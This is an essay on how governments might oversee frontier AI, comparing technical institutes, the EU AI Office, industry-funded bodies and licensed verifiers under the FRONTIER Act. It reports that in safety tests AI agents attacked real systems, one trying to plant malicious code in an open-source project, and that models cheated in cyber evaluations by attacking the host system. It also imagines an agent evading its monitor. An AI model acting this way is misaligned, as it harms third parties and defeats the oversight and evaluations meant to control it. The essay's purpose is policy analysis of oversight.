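Britain is not unusual in this. Schwab and colleagues, a team from the research programme Arcadia Impact and the think tank The Future Society, studied nineteen national jurisdictions and the EU. They call these "middle powers" because none has a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but all have some influence as markets or rule-makers. They include France, Japan, Britain, Kenya, Peru and Nigeria. The team chose the jurisdictions for regional spread and for the languages its members could cover, so they are not a random sample.

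In June and July 2026, researchers searched laws, official guidance, strategies and bills for rules on assessing systemic risks, evaluating AI, prohibiting or monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 provisions in 101 documents and recorded 205 cases where a completed search found nothing. An AI model helped extract most of the provisions, a researcher checked each against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction. The study excludes defence and national security, so it would miss any secret arrangement with an intelligence agency.

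The documents named 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI. Of these, 113 existed before they took on AI, and only nine were dedicated AI regulators. Schwab and colleagues call this governance built on "borrowed institutions". They found good reasons to rely on existing bodies, which more often had enforcement powers. About half of all the bodies had such powers, but only four of the 31 created for AI did, and one of those four existed only in a Kenyan bill. Requirements for independent checks also tended to come from financial supervision and data protection. For example, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects licensed firms to have qualified outsiders review the cyber security of their AI suppliers every year.

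This is decent evidence that borrowing existing institutions is practical, but much weaker evidence that it works. The researchers read the rules but did not observe how regulators applied them, and they present the role of borrowed institutions as a hypothesis for others to test. These governments also had little choice, because none could regulate a frontier developer at home. Their example is therefore a weaker guide to what the United States should do.

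The findings on evaluation are worse for the sectoral model. Sixteen of the original twenty jurisdictions had evaluation provisions, or seventeen counting Dubai's financial centre separately. Self-assessment was the majority approach in eleven of those seventeen. Of 136 evaluation provisions, 90 involved self-assessment and 30 allowed for an independent third party, with some offering a choice. Only six were in binding law. The organisation assessing itself was often a user of the AI rather than its developer. A hospital that assesses its own AI tool for reading scans may know little about the underlying model, and the regulator reading the hospital's report knows even less.

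### Risks that exist before anyone uses the model

In July 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during its tests. Schwab and colleagues report that AISI counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. No hospital or bank was using the agents for its work, so no sector regulator had a reason to be watching. The same would be true if a developer's internal agent sabotaged its own monitoring.

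Dangerous capabilities cause a similar problem. If someone at home asks a chatbot for help culturing a pathogen, a health regulator has no licence to withdraw from that person, and probably none to withdraw from the developer. The police can act on evidence of a crime, but by then the model is on sale. Existing reporting duties may not help, because they begin with events such as a data breach, a service failure or a suspicious payment, and a model could acquire a dangerous ability without causing any of these.

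Only four of the 97 sectoral provisions in the twenty-jurisdiction study targeted the general-purpose model itself for evaluation. Three were from Singapore and one was from Britain, and regulators could not enforce any of them.

Defenders of the sectoral model can reply that if hospitals, banks and network operators are allowed to buy only models with good safety evidence, developers will have to produce that evidence. Japan already does something similar in government purchasing, where a 2026 guideline requires suppliers of generative AI to pass checks before release and again after a major update to the model. This could work well for faults that customers care about, such as unreliability. But a hospital has little reason to ask whether the model underlying its scan reader can help make a weapon, and purchasing rules don't cover a model that the developer keeps for itself.

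A better reply is to add a central technical unit that serves all the regulators. It would test each frontier model once, for hacking ability, deception and a tendency to go beyond its assigned task, and share the results. The MHRA would then add its own tests on medical scans, and the financial regulators would add tests on fraud. The unit could also collect incident reports from every sector, and might notice that the hospital, the bank and the grid had the same faulty update.

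In 2023 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) outlined a federally funded research centre, which would work for government without being part of it, to review AI tools for agencies. The agencies would provide its basic budget, supplemented by fees from companies submitting tools. An agency would ask the centre to review a tool, receive a recommendation and make the decision itself. SCSP expected the centre to build lasting expertise with fewer conflicts of interest than experts borrowed from industry. It was less sure that the centre would save money or attract good people, and it feared that agencies would rubber-stamp the recommendations. Britain's white paper also included a central function, but to coordinate regulators, and UK AISI now does the testing.

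Adding such a unit means accepting that some facts about a model matter in every use and that one group of specialists should establish them, which is much of the argument for a single regulator. The unit would also need access to models before any sector had bought them, and a hospital regulator usually cannot demand such access from a developer.

Someone also has to act on what the unit finds. Suppose it concludes that a new model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. The MHRA could refuse a medical tool built on the model and the financial regulators could warn banks, but the developer could still sell the model to the public. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU's can act on its results. A government that gives the unit, or a minister it advises, the power to stop a release will have created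 a single regulator for frontier models and left their uses to the sector regulators.

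## The case for a technical institute inside a government department

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American technical institutes, are already the kind of central testing unit that sector regulators would need. Their supporters think governments should strengthen them before, or instead of, creating a regulator that can block a release. People sometimes call such institutes "embedded" because they sit inside a government department, whereas the evaluators in the SAFE draft would be embedded in an AI company.

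An institute can start quickly because it needs no new law. A minister can find money in an existing budget, hire a few specialists and ask developers for access. Britain launched its institute in November 2023. By the following February it had hired 23 researchers and begun testing models before release, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. It had a head start because it grew out of a taskforce that ministers had set up earlier that year. But most of SAFE's measures would begin only 18 months after Congress passed it, and an institute can test many models in that time.

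A technical institute can also change course easily. When an American agency revises a binding rule, it has to give public notice, take comments and explain each change, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out. Those steps protect companies from arbitrary rules, but they are poorly suited to a field where tests become outdated within months. An institute whose tests are not binding can drop a useless benchmark immediately.

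For judging a model, the most important argument is that companies may share more with a body that cannot punish them. A developer that shows a regulator a serious flaw gives it evidence for refusing the product, so the developer's lawyers will want to review everything first. If the developer shows the same flaw to an institute, it gets free expert help. American aviation relies on this idea. Pilots send confidential reports of near misses to NASA instead of the aviation regulator because NASA cannot suspend their licences.

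Finally, a government body can use secret information. Testing whether a model helps with the design of a nuclear weapon requires someone who knows which of its answers are correct, and companies have no right to that knowledge. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from about mid-2025, proposes an enlarged CAISI with its own high-security computing centre, whose director could warn the President directly. The memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for such tests, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. If the estimate is right, the shortage of computing power is less serious for testers than it looks. Security is the harder problem, because a centre that holds a model's weights alongside weapons data would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

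### CAISI's mandate and agreements

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established it under its present purpose in June 2025 and made it the AI industry's main point of contact in government for testing. No statute defines its job. It is a research unit whose head reports to the director of NIST, and NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes it as a "startup within government". (The extra S comes from a new official name, in which "Super Intelligence" replaces "AI".)

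NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's mandate. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, checks them for backdoors, and helps industry write voluntary standards.

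Part of CAISI's job is to promote American AI. It is supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Its chief of staff listed five focus areas in a presentation for NIST (2026). The first was spreading AI through the US economy, and none mentioned alignment.

Five developers had agreements with CAISI by May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated their terms to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May. Their agreements cover testing before and after release, and developers may supply models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.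 That is a real concession, because testers learn little about how well a model could carry out a break-in if it refuses to discuss one.

CAISI divides its work among small teams. The cyber team measures how well models find software flaws and write code to exploit them. The chemistry and biology team tests, among other things, how well models can design biological molecules. An agent security team studies whether outsiders can hijack AI agents. It also studies reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. Reward hacking is a kind of alignment failure, so CAISI does some alignment work even though its mandate emphasizes other areas.

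The frontier assessment team works with developers on tests before release, and writes reports, briefings and memos for officials. The public sees less of this work. In June the administration reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing its model reports, and the assessments that NIST has published since then are of Chinese models.

The word "unclassified" in CAISI's mandate weakens the argument about access to secrets, at least in America. CAISI develops methods with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies, but the NSA is responsible for the classified cyber benchmark. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to bring secret knowledge into model evaluations do not yet exist in usable form, so this advantage is still mostly planned.

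### How UK AISI works

UK AISI's access also depends on agreements. The British government has memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that commit each company to work with the institute, according to UK AISI. In late 2025 it added a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data access and joint work on monitoring the reasoning that models write out. An agreement with Microsoft followed in May 2026.

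UK AISI studies more kinds of risk than CAISI's mandate emphasises. Besides hacking, chemistry and biology, it tests how persuasive models are, whether they would sabotage safety research, and whether they deliberately underperform in tests. It has also run test attacks on the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their AI agents. An overseer cannot examine those monitors by testing a finished model, so this work is some of the best evidence that a body without legal powers can gain access to a company's internal safeguards.

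Its results go to the developers, who can then fix the faults, and to other parts of government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use AI, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister. It publishes far more than CAISI does, including the software it uses to run tests. (It also has several times the money and staff.)

### What the two institutes have found

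In July 2026 the institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their assessment a week after the model's release and four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to publish the weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests.

In one test, Kimi K3 tried to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best models reached it on 20 of the 41 on average. The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the most capable American models got to step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

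Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent, so it proves that the model can complete the attack but gives little indication of how often it would. The network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The evaluators explained these limits. The evaluation is good work as a quick judgement of relative capability. The American models were tested with system-level safeguards switched off, which required their developers' permission.

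UK AISI has also tested the leading American models on its own. In April, it found that Claude Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at multi-step cyberattacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. A second developer had reached this level soon after the first, which suggested that the ability was not limited to Anthropic's models.

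Its findings about behaviour are more surprising. In July the institute reported cheating in all its cyber evaluations. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the target, including the one hosting the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that the methods varied between model families, and that the institute thought both training and raw ability shaped the cheating. In September the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, attempted unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Comparing successive models on the same kind of task seems a promising way to get evidence about alignment from outside the company.

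The institute discovered its best-known case by accident. According to UK AISI, it was comparing two practice networks in 122 runs with seven models when agents took the nineteen actions mentioned earlier against real systems and people. In the worst, according to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026), an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. A person working on the project rejected the code, and investigators found no harm. The testers had given the agents internet access and turned off the models' filters against cyber misuse. To its credit, the institute disclosed the incident, but its own test environment had let the agents reach real systems, showing that an overseer that tests dangerous models can itself become a source of danger.

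### Who gets the credit in system cards

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that CAISI found.

The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) fits that account. It shows three sections for UK AISI, on alignment, safeguards and monitorability (how well an observer can follow what the model is doing from its written reasoning), and none for CAISI. However, the card for the previous model, *GPT-5.5*, has separate entries for both institutes under its cyber evaluations, one level below where the newer contents list stops. CAISI may therefore have contributed without appearing in the newer list.

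The security blog Penligent reports that, according to the GPT-5.6 card, UK AISI got past the model's cyber safeguards in every round of testing before launch, and that OpenAI fixed the specific weaknesses the institute found. Anthropic said that testing of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by the US government, UK AISI and others had found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests (Quartz, 2026). The testers could still have found narrower weaknesses, so Anthropic's statement is compatible with Transformer's account.

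UK AISI has the stronger public record, but system cards are a poor basis for ranking the two institutes' competence. Developers choose what goes into the cards, and CAISI may give its most serious findings only to officials. OpenAI has also said that its work with NIST, which houses CAISI, yielded insights into two novel vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop.

### When a developer withholds a model

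In September 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of UK AISI's pre-release testing, which challenges the claim that companies share more with a powerless body. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic had already paused some outside cyber evaluations after the incident with the open-source project, and was reviewing its security testing. Anthropic had let the institute test Mythos 5, even though only selected American organisations could use that model. It is unclear why the company treated the next version differently.

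Anthropic may have had a good reason, since an evaluation that lets an agent reach real systems should stop until someone has fixed the environment. But the company also published its own assessment, in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulated runs, down from roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. An outside evaluator should check an improvement that large before release, especially when the model still fails so often. Anthropic could, however, decline any request from UK AISI for the model.

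This case doesn't refute the argument about sharing. Developers have given the institutes models without safeguards and access to internal monitors, and a regulator might have had to fight for both. But the case shows that voluntary access, even when extensive, can stop when an overseer most needs it.

### The EU AI Office

The European Union has tried to combine cooperation with legal power. Its AI Office sits inside the European Commission, the EU's executive, much as CAISI sits inside the Commerce Department. But since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to compel developers of general-purpose models to cooperate.

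The EU AI Office's powers are meant to escalate, starting with demands for documents, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The law calls these demands "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the next steps as testing the model and requiring the developer to reduce risks, with restriction, withdrawal or recall reserved for serious cases. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This delay matters less for frontier AI than for most products because developers replace their best models so often.

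The office prefers to start with discussion and keeps its formal powers for cases where that fails. In the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), officials call "technical compliance dialogues" their first tool of choice and say that, in one important way, "nothing changes in August". They had spent the previous year receiving information from developers and discussing how to assess and reduce risks.

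As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have publicly used any of these powers against a developer of general-purpose models, though it may have sent information requests in private. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quotes an official promising "constructive dialogue". It also quotes a trade body for small technology firms that complained of Europe's "silence" after an AI system carried out an autonomous intrusion just before the powers took effect.

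The European office prefers cooperation even though it can impose large fines, which gives supporters of voluntary institutes some encouragement. Supporters of regulation will answer that developers cooperate more readily when they know about the fines. Evidence from Europe could help settle the matter, because the office held this sort of dialogue for a year without enforcement powers and has continued it since gaining them. Officials should be able to tell whether developers have become more open or more guarded, but nobody seems to have published that comparison yet.

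### OpenAI's blueprint

The plan mentioned earlier, in which CAISI must evaluate each model but cannot block it, comes from OpenAI. In its blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, dated 2 June 2026, the company asks Congress to put CAISI in statute, give it access to classified computing, and have its director report to a cabinet member. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them before public release.

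CAISI would examine each model's capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk, and could recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response. Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Other parts of the blueprint would put some pressure on developers. Federal agencies could use a frontier model only if it had gone through a recognised safety evaluation, so a developer that released a model after a missed deadline might still lose government customers. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine work inside the companies, including progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws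 on the same risks.

In her critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan argues that the compulsory evaluation would bind developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. In practice it would be close to advisory, like a disclosure rule with a well-funded team of government testers attached. She thinks that is good enough for most risks, but it fails for the worst ones, because neither publicity nor a later lawsuit can undo a biological attack.

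The deadline makes this worse. Suppose CAISI has two teams, each evaluation takes one team three weeks, and five developers each release a model every two months. The teams could complete about 34 evaluations a year, enough for the 30 models that would arrive. But rivals often release close together. If four models arrived in the same week with a 30-day deadline, the teams would finish two on day 21 and the other two on day 42, so developers could release the second pair on day 30 without a verdict. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. In this example, a 12-day extension would give the teams time to finish.

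Khan also warns that if Congress overrode state laws before CAISI had working methods, California's existing rules could disappear with nothing ready to replace them. She objects, too, that CAISI would develop its measures of self-improvement together with the companies, using data they supplied. Whoever designs the benchmark largely decides what counts as dangerous, so she wants published methods, independent checks, and a public body with final approval of the text. Finally, she asks why the blueprint relies so much on private assessors when there are only about five frontier developers and the government could assess them itself.

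OpenAI's blueprint warns against a "single institutional gatekeeper", and Khan accepts that avoiding a government censor is a legitimate aim. But she objects that the design achieves this by removing the only hard stop. Extending the deadline would preserve OpenAI's main principle, and I see little reason for OpenAI to resist it unless the company values speed more than the evaluation.

### If nobody has to listen

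The main objection to a technical institute is that everyone can ignore it. The clearest example is the export controls on Mythos and Fable in June. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, Transformer reported, but the evaluations had little influence. The decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The government's experts were peripheral even though it was restricting a model, whereas people usually worry that a government will allow one its experts consider dangerous.

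The institutes' best reply is that their findings can matter even if they have no power of their own. OpenAI fixed weaknesses that UK AISI reported, and UK AISI's work feeds into regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. The American government had power in June, when the Commerce Department forced a model off the market, but no rule required the people using that power to consult the specialists in the same department. Congress could require them to obtain CAISI's assessment and explain in writing any departure from it, without giving CAISI the power to punish developers.

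That reply is convincing for faults a developer wants to fix. A hole in a safeguard embarrasses the company, and closing it may take only days. The reply is much weaker when the only remedy is to hold back a finished model while competitors release theirs. If UK AISI concluded that a model deceived its overseers and that nobody knew how to train this out, the developer would have to give up revenue on the advice of a body it could stop inviting to test its models.

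Some American lawmakers want to keep the institute and attach consequences to its work. Earlier in 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell co-sponsored a bill that would put CAISI in statute and have it develop voluntary testing standards. In October she went further and proposed a framework under which NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, which government and outside testers would check continuously, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). An aide said enforcement was still to be worked out and could include civil or criminal penalties.

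## The case for a supervised industry body or licensed private verifiers

Many of the 2026 proposals assume that government will never match the AI companies' staff and does not need to. Private specialists paid by the industry would test the models and, in some versions, draft the rules. A public agency would have the final say.

The most concrete part of the argument is that an industry-funded body could pay engineers more than the government can. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. Frontier developers could easily afford the $100 million needed for a hundred of them, but Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. In April, before Google and Hassabis took up the idea, Thomas, a law graduate who has worked in the White House budget office, proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator.

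Thomas also expects industry specialists to write better rules, and faster, because they already know how developers train and test models. They would also have a reason to enforce the rules. Each rule burdens some developers more than others, so at least one company should always want it applied to its rivals. That seems optimistic for an industry with about five leading firms, which might find it easier not to enforce the rules against one another.

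A private board would also be harder for a president to control, now that the Supreme Court has let presidents dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary regulator high salaries, industry funding and faster procedures. It has never done so, but it has set up supervised industry bodies for stockbroking, futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

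### How the industry body would work

Under Thomas's plan, any company with a model trained using 10^26 or more operations would have to join the industry body. The supervising agency would set that threshold, and the capability test that would eventually replace it, because members would be tempted to draw the line to suit themselves. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote. American cloud companies could offer a foreign developer's closed model only after the body had certified it. The agency would keep a register of the models with published weights that it had cleared.

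FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and Thomas wants a similar independent majority of two or three. Developers would elect the industry governors. An independent candidate would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones, and the agency could veto the choice. Such a majority is thin, since on a board of 22 the ten industry governors need only two public ones to win a vote. Nguyen and colleagues also report a worry about "composition drift" at FINRA, in which public governors' shifting conflicts of interest can pull the board away from public priorities.

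The body's technical staff would draft rules with specialists on loan from developers. The board would vote on each rule, but the rule would take effect only if the supervising agency approved it, because American courts do not let a private body make binding law on its own. If the industry stalled, the agency could demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the industry's version was inadequate. Thomas thinks developers would rather write a rule themselves than have officials write it.

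A separate group of examiners would check developers' work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, so they could gather the evidence about alignment that pre-release tests miss. Models would have to pass safety evaluations before use, including models that a developer used only internally.

Suppose the examiners find that an internal coding agent has been evading its monitor, and the developer says the examiners misread the logs. The two sides would first try to agree on a remedy. If they failed, the case would go to a formal hearing, and the developer could then appeal to the board, then to the supervising agency, and then to a federal court. The body could order extra testing or stricter monitoring, while the agency would handle large fines and the suspension of released models. Thomas does not say whether the developer could keep using the agent during the appeals,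 which could matter more than the final ruling.

The money would come from a levy on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. No single developer could then threaten to stop paying. If customers spent $300 billion a year on computing, a levy of 0.1 percent would raise $300 million. Congress would set upper and lower limits on the rate, and the agency would approve the budget.

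Thomas would build the supervising agency out of CAISI. The part of CAISI that tests models before release would stay in the Commerce Department but leave NIST, which sets standards and does not regulate.

### What became of the FINRA-style plans

Google proposed a FINRA-style body in June, and Hassabis followed with his own essay on 14 July. According to Thomas, Hassabis told the news site Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year. On 17 July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Under that plan, the new regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas thinks the SEC knows more than anyone about supervising such bodies, but lacks the technical skill and security clearances to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats.

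Neither plan appears to have produced an organisation by early December. The three main bills in Congress would give the job to the Commerce Department instead of the SEC, and none would create an industry body with its own rulebook. The White House has relied on its September accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

According to Reuters, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the 31 December deadline for hiring outside auditors. The companies must therefore choose their auditors before they know what standards their controls have to meet. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored a critical audit might anger the White House but would not break the law.

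### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would require outside checks but would not create an industry body. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House in July with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan's office (2026) described private verifiers as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" when promoting an earlier draft. Fathom, a group that supports the bill, hopes for a competitive market in verification.

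The July bill sorted developers into three tiers, with each tier also bound by the duties of those below it. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the thresholds:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
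| Large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an auditor every year to check compliance |
| Very large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) for continuing assessment |

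Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company enters a higher tier only if it meets both the revenue and spending thresholds. A developer that spent $12 billion on a model, used it only internally and had almost no revenue would stay in the lowest tier and need no verifier. The new official in charge, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could not close this gap, because the bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them. If new methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing, the bill could fail to cover those models at all.

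To get a licence, a would-be verifier would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would get developers to fix problems, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate.

Once hired, the verifier could see a developer's unredacted records at any time. It would assess the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards as a whole. This is closer to certifying a company's processes, which Nguyen and colleagues recommend, than to passing or failing a single model.

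The verifier would decide whether a model's safeguards were good enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. At a 6 percent chance, the expected loss is $60 billion and the model fails. No existing evaluation can reliably distinguish those two probabilities, so the verifier would have wide discretion.

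The bill requires developers to report some alignment failures as incidents. For example, they must report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

### From a verifier's warning to an emergency order

A verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary. The bill uses the same harm threshold as Anthropic's draft (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage) but covers more causes, including chemical weapons, nuclear weapons, and crimes such as extortion that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

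The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. Without renewal, two consecutive orders would restrict a model for 135 days. That may be enough time to repair a safeguard, but if nobody knew how to stop a model from deceiving its overseers, the Secretary would have to make a new finding every 90 days to keep the restriction in place.

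The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, so the burden of proof falls on the government, as in Anthropic's draft. But unlike officials under that draft, the Secretary could act before defending the decision. Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million per violation per day.

These orders would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which would make it harder to repeat June's use of export controls against Anthropic. Companies would find government action somewhat more predictable, but officials would lose the other tools they have improvised, and the orders would depend on someone recognising the danger in time.

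### How the bill changed between June and December

The sponsors' June discussion draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Every large developer would have needed a verifier, and CAISI would have licensed them. The July bill gave the licensing to the new Under Secretary and required verifiers only for very large developers. It also cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. (That deadline is separate from the one for a verifier's warning.)

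The July bill still barred states from adding their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The laws it targeted included safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. States would have kept their powers over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. Rep. Trahan's office said this narrower version won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge. But ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the limits on states, and criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

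On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated bill, with the full text to follow, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. It keeps the private verifiers and the power to block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking. The bill may have lost its main Republican sponsor because it dropped the limits on states. Without those limits, California's rules would stay in force if federal verification started slowly or badly.

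### When the company pays its own examiner

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities paid credit-rating agencies to rate those securities. A bank that disliked a rating could hire a different agency, and many securities with top ratings later collapsed. Nguyen and colleagues call this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

The comparison fits licensed verifiers better than an industry body. A developer could not leave Thomas's body for a more lenient one, and the levy on computing would keep the examiners' income from depending on any one company's goodwill. Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would hire its own verifier. With only about five frontier developers, a verifier might have two clients and lose half its income by upsetting one, so competition would reward leniency at least as much as skill.

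The July bill tries to prevent this in several ways. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether they were still independent of the industry. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The exception would be if it had identified the fault and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make, which gives verifiers a strong reason to record the problems they find.

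However, that penalty works only once somebody discovers the failure. A lenient verifier could collect fees for years before a rare catastrophe exposed its poor work. Congress could do more by having the Under Secretary assign verifiers to developers and pay the verifiers from a common levy, so that they wouldn't lose clients by being strict.

Nguyen and colleagues would go further and divide the work into three parts with separate funding. Only funders outside the industry would pay for writing the definitions of "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, which would make different evaluators' results comparable. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations, for example the defence research organisation RAND together with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group.

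They would also tie several years of company funding to guaranteed access to models, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either. Careers in evaluation, with rules on conflicts of interest, would discourage people from treating the job as a step towards a post at a developer. Thomas's plan satisfies only some of these conditions, because industry money would pay for the rules as well as the examinations. Nguyen and colleagues expect allied governments to be reluctant to accept the judgements of an industry-funded body, and they want seats for those governments and for public-interest groups from the start.

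### Who supervises the verifiers

A public agency has the final say only if its staff can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. If a verifier reports that a model failed every biology test, officials can check little more than the paperwork unless they can judge whether the tests were hard enough and whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's full ability.

The July bill gave little sign of how the government would acquire that skill. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the office. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, verifiers, and which changes to a model or framework are large enough to trigger new duties. CAISI could help, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as a tiny division that had no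 permanent leader and whose staff were reporting to the White House.

Supporters reasonably reply that checking an evaluation takes less work than running one. An agency that repeated one test in ten would need far fewer people than the verifiers employ. It could also give every verifier the same model with a planted fault and see which of them found it. The July bill lets expert panels advise on granting and revoking licences, so the Under Secretary would not need to have every specialist on staff.

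But the people repeating the tests would have to be about as skilled as the people who ran them first. Private verifiers could reduce the number of specialists the government needs, but it would still have to hire some excellent ones.

### Findings that nobody can publish

Unlike FINRA's examiners, an AI evaluator might discover military secrets. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December the National Security Agency urged immediate action to upgrade cryptography after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies said that each had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and were withholding their methods.

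If a private verifier had made that discovery, it would have needed cleared staff, secure computers and someone in government to tell. The July FRONTIER bill requires a secure way to submit reports, but its 72-hour referral goes to the Commerce Secretary, who would then have to bring in the security agencies. Spies would also target the verifier, and an industry body with early access to every developer's models would be a bigger target.

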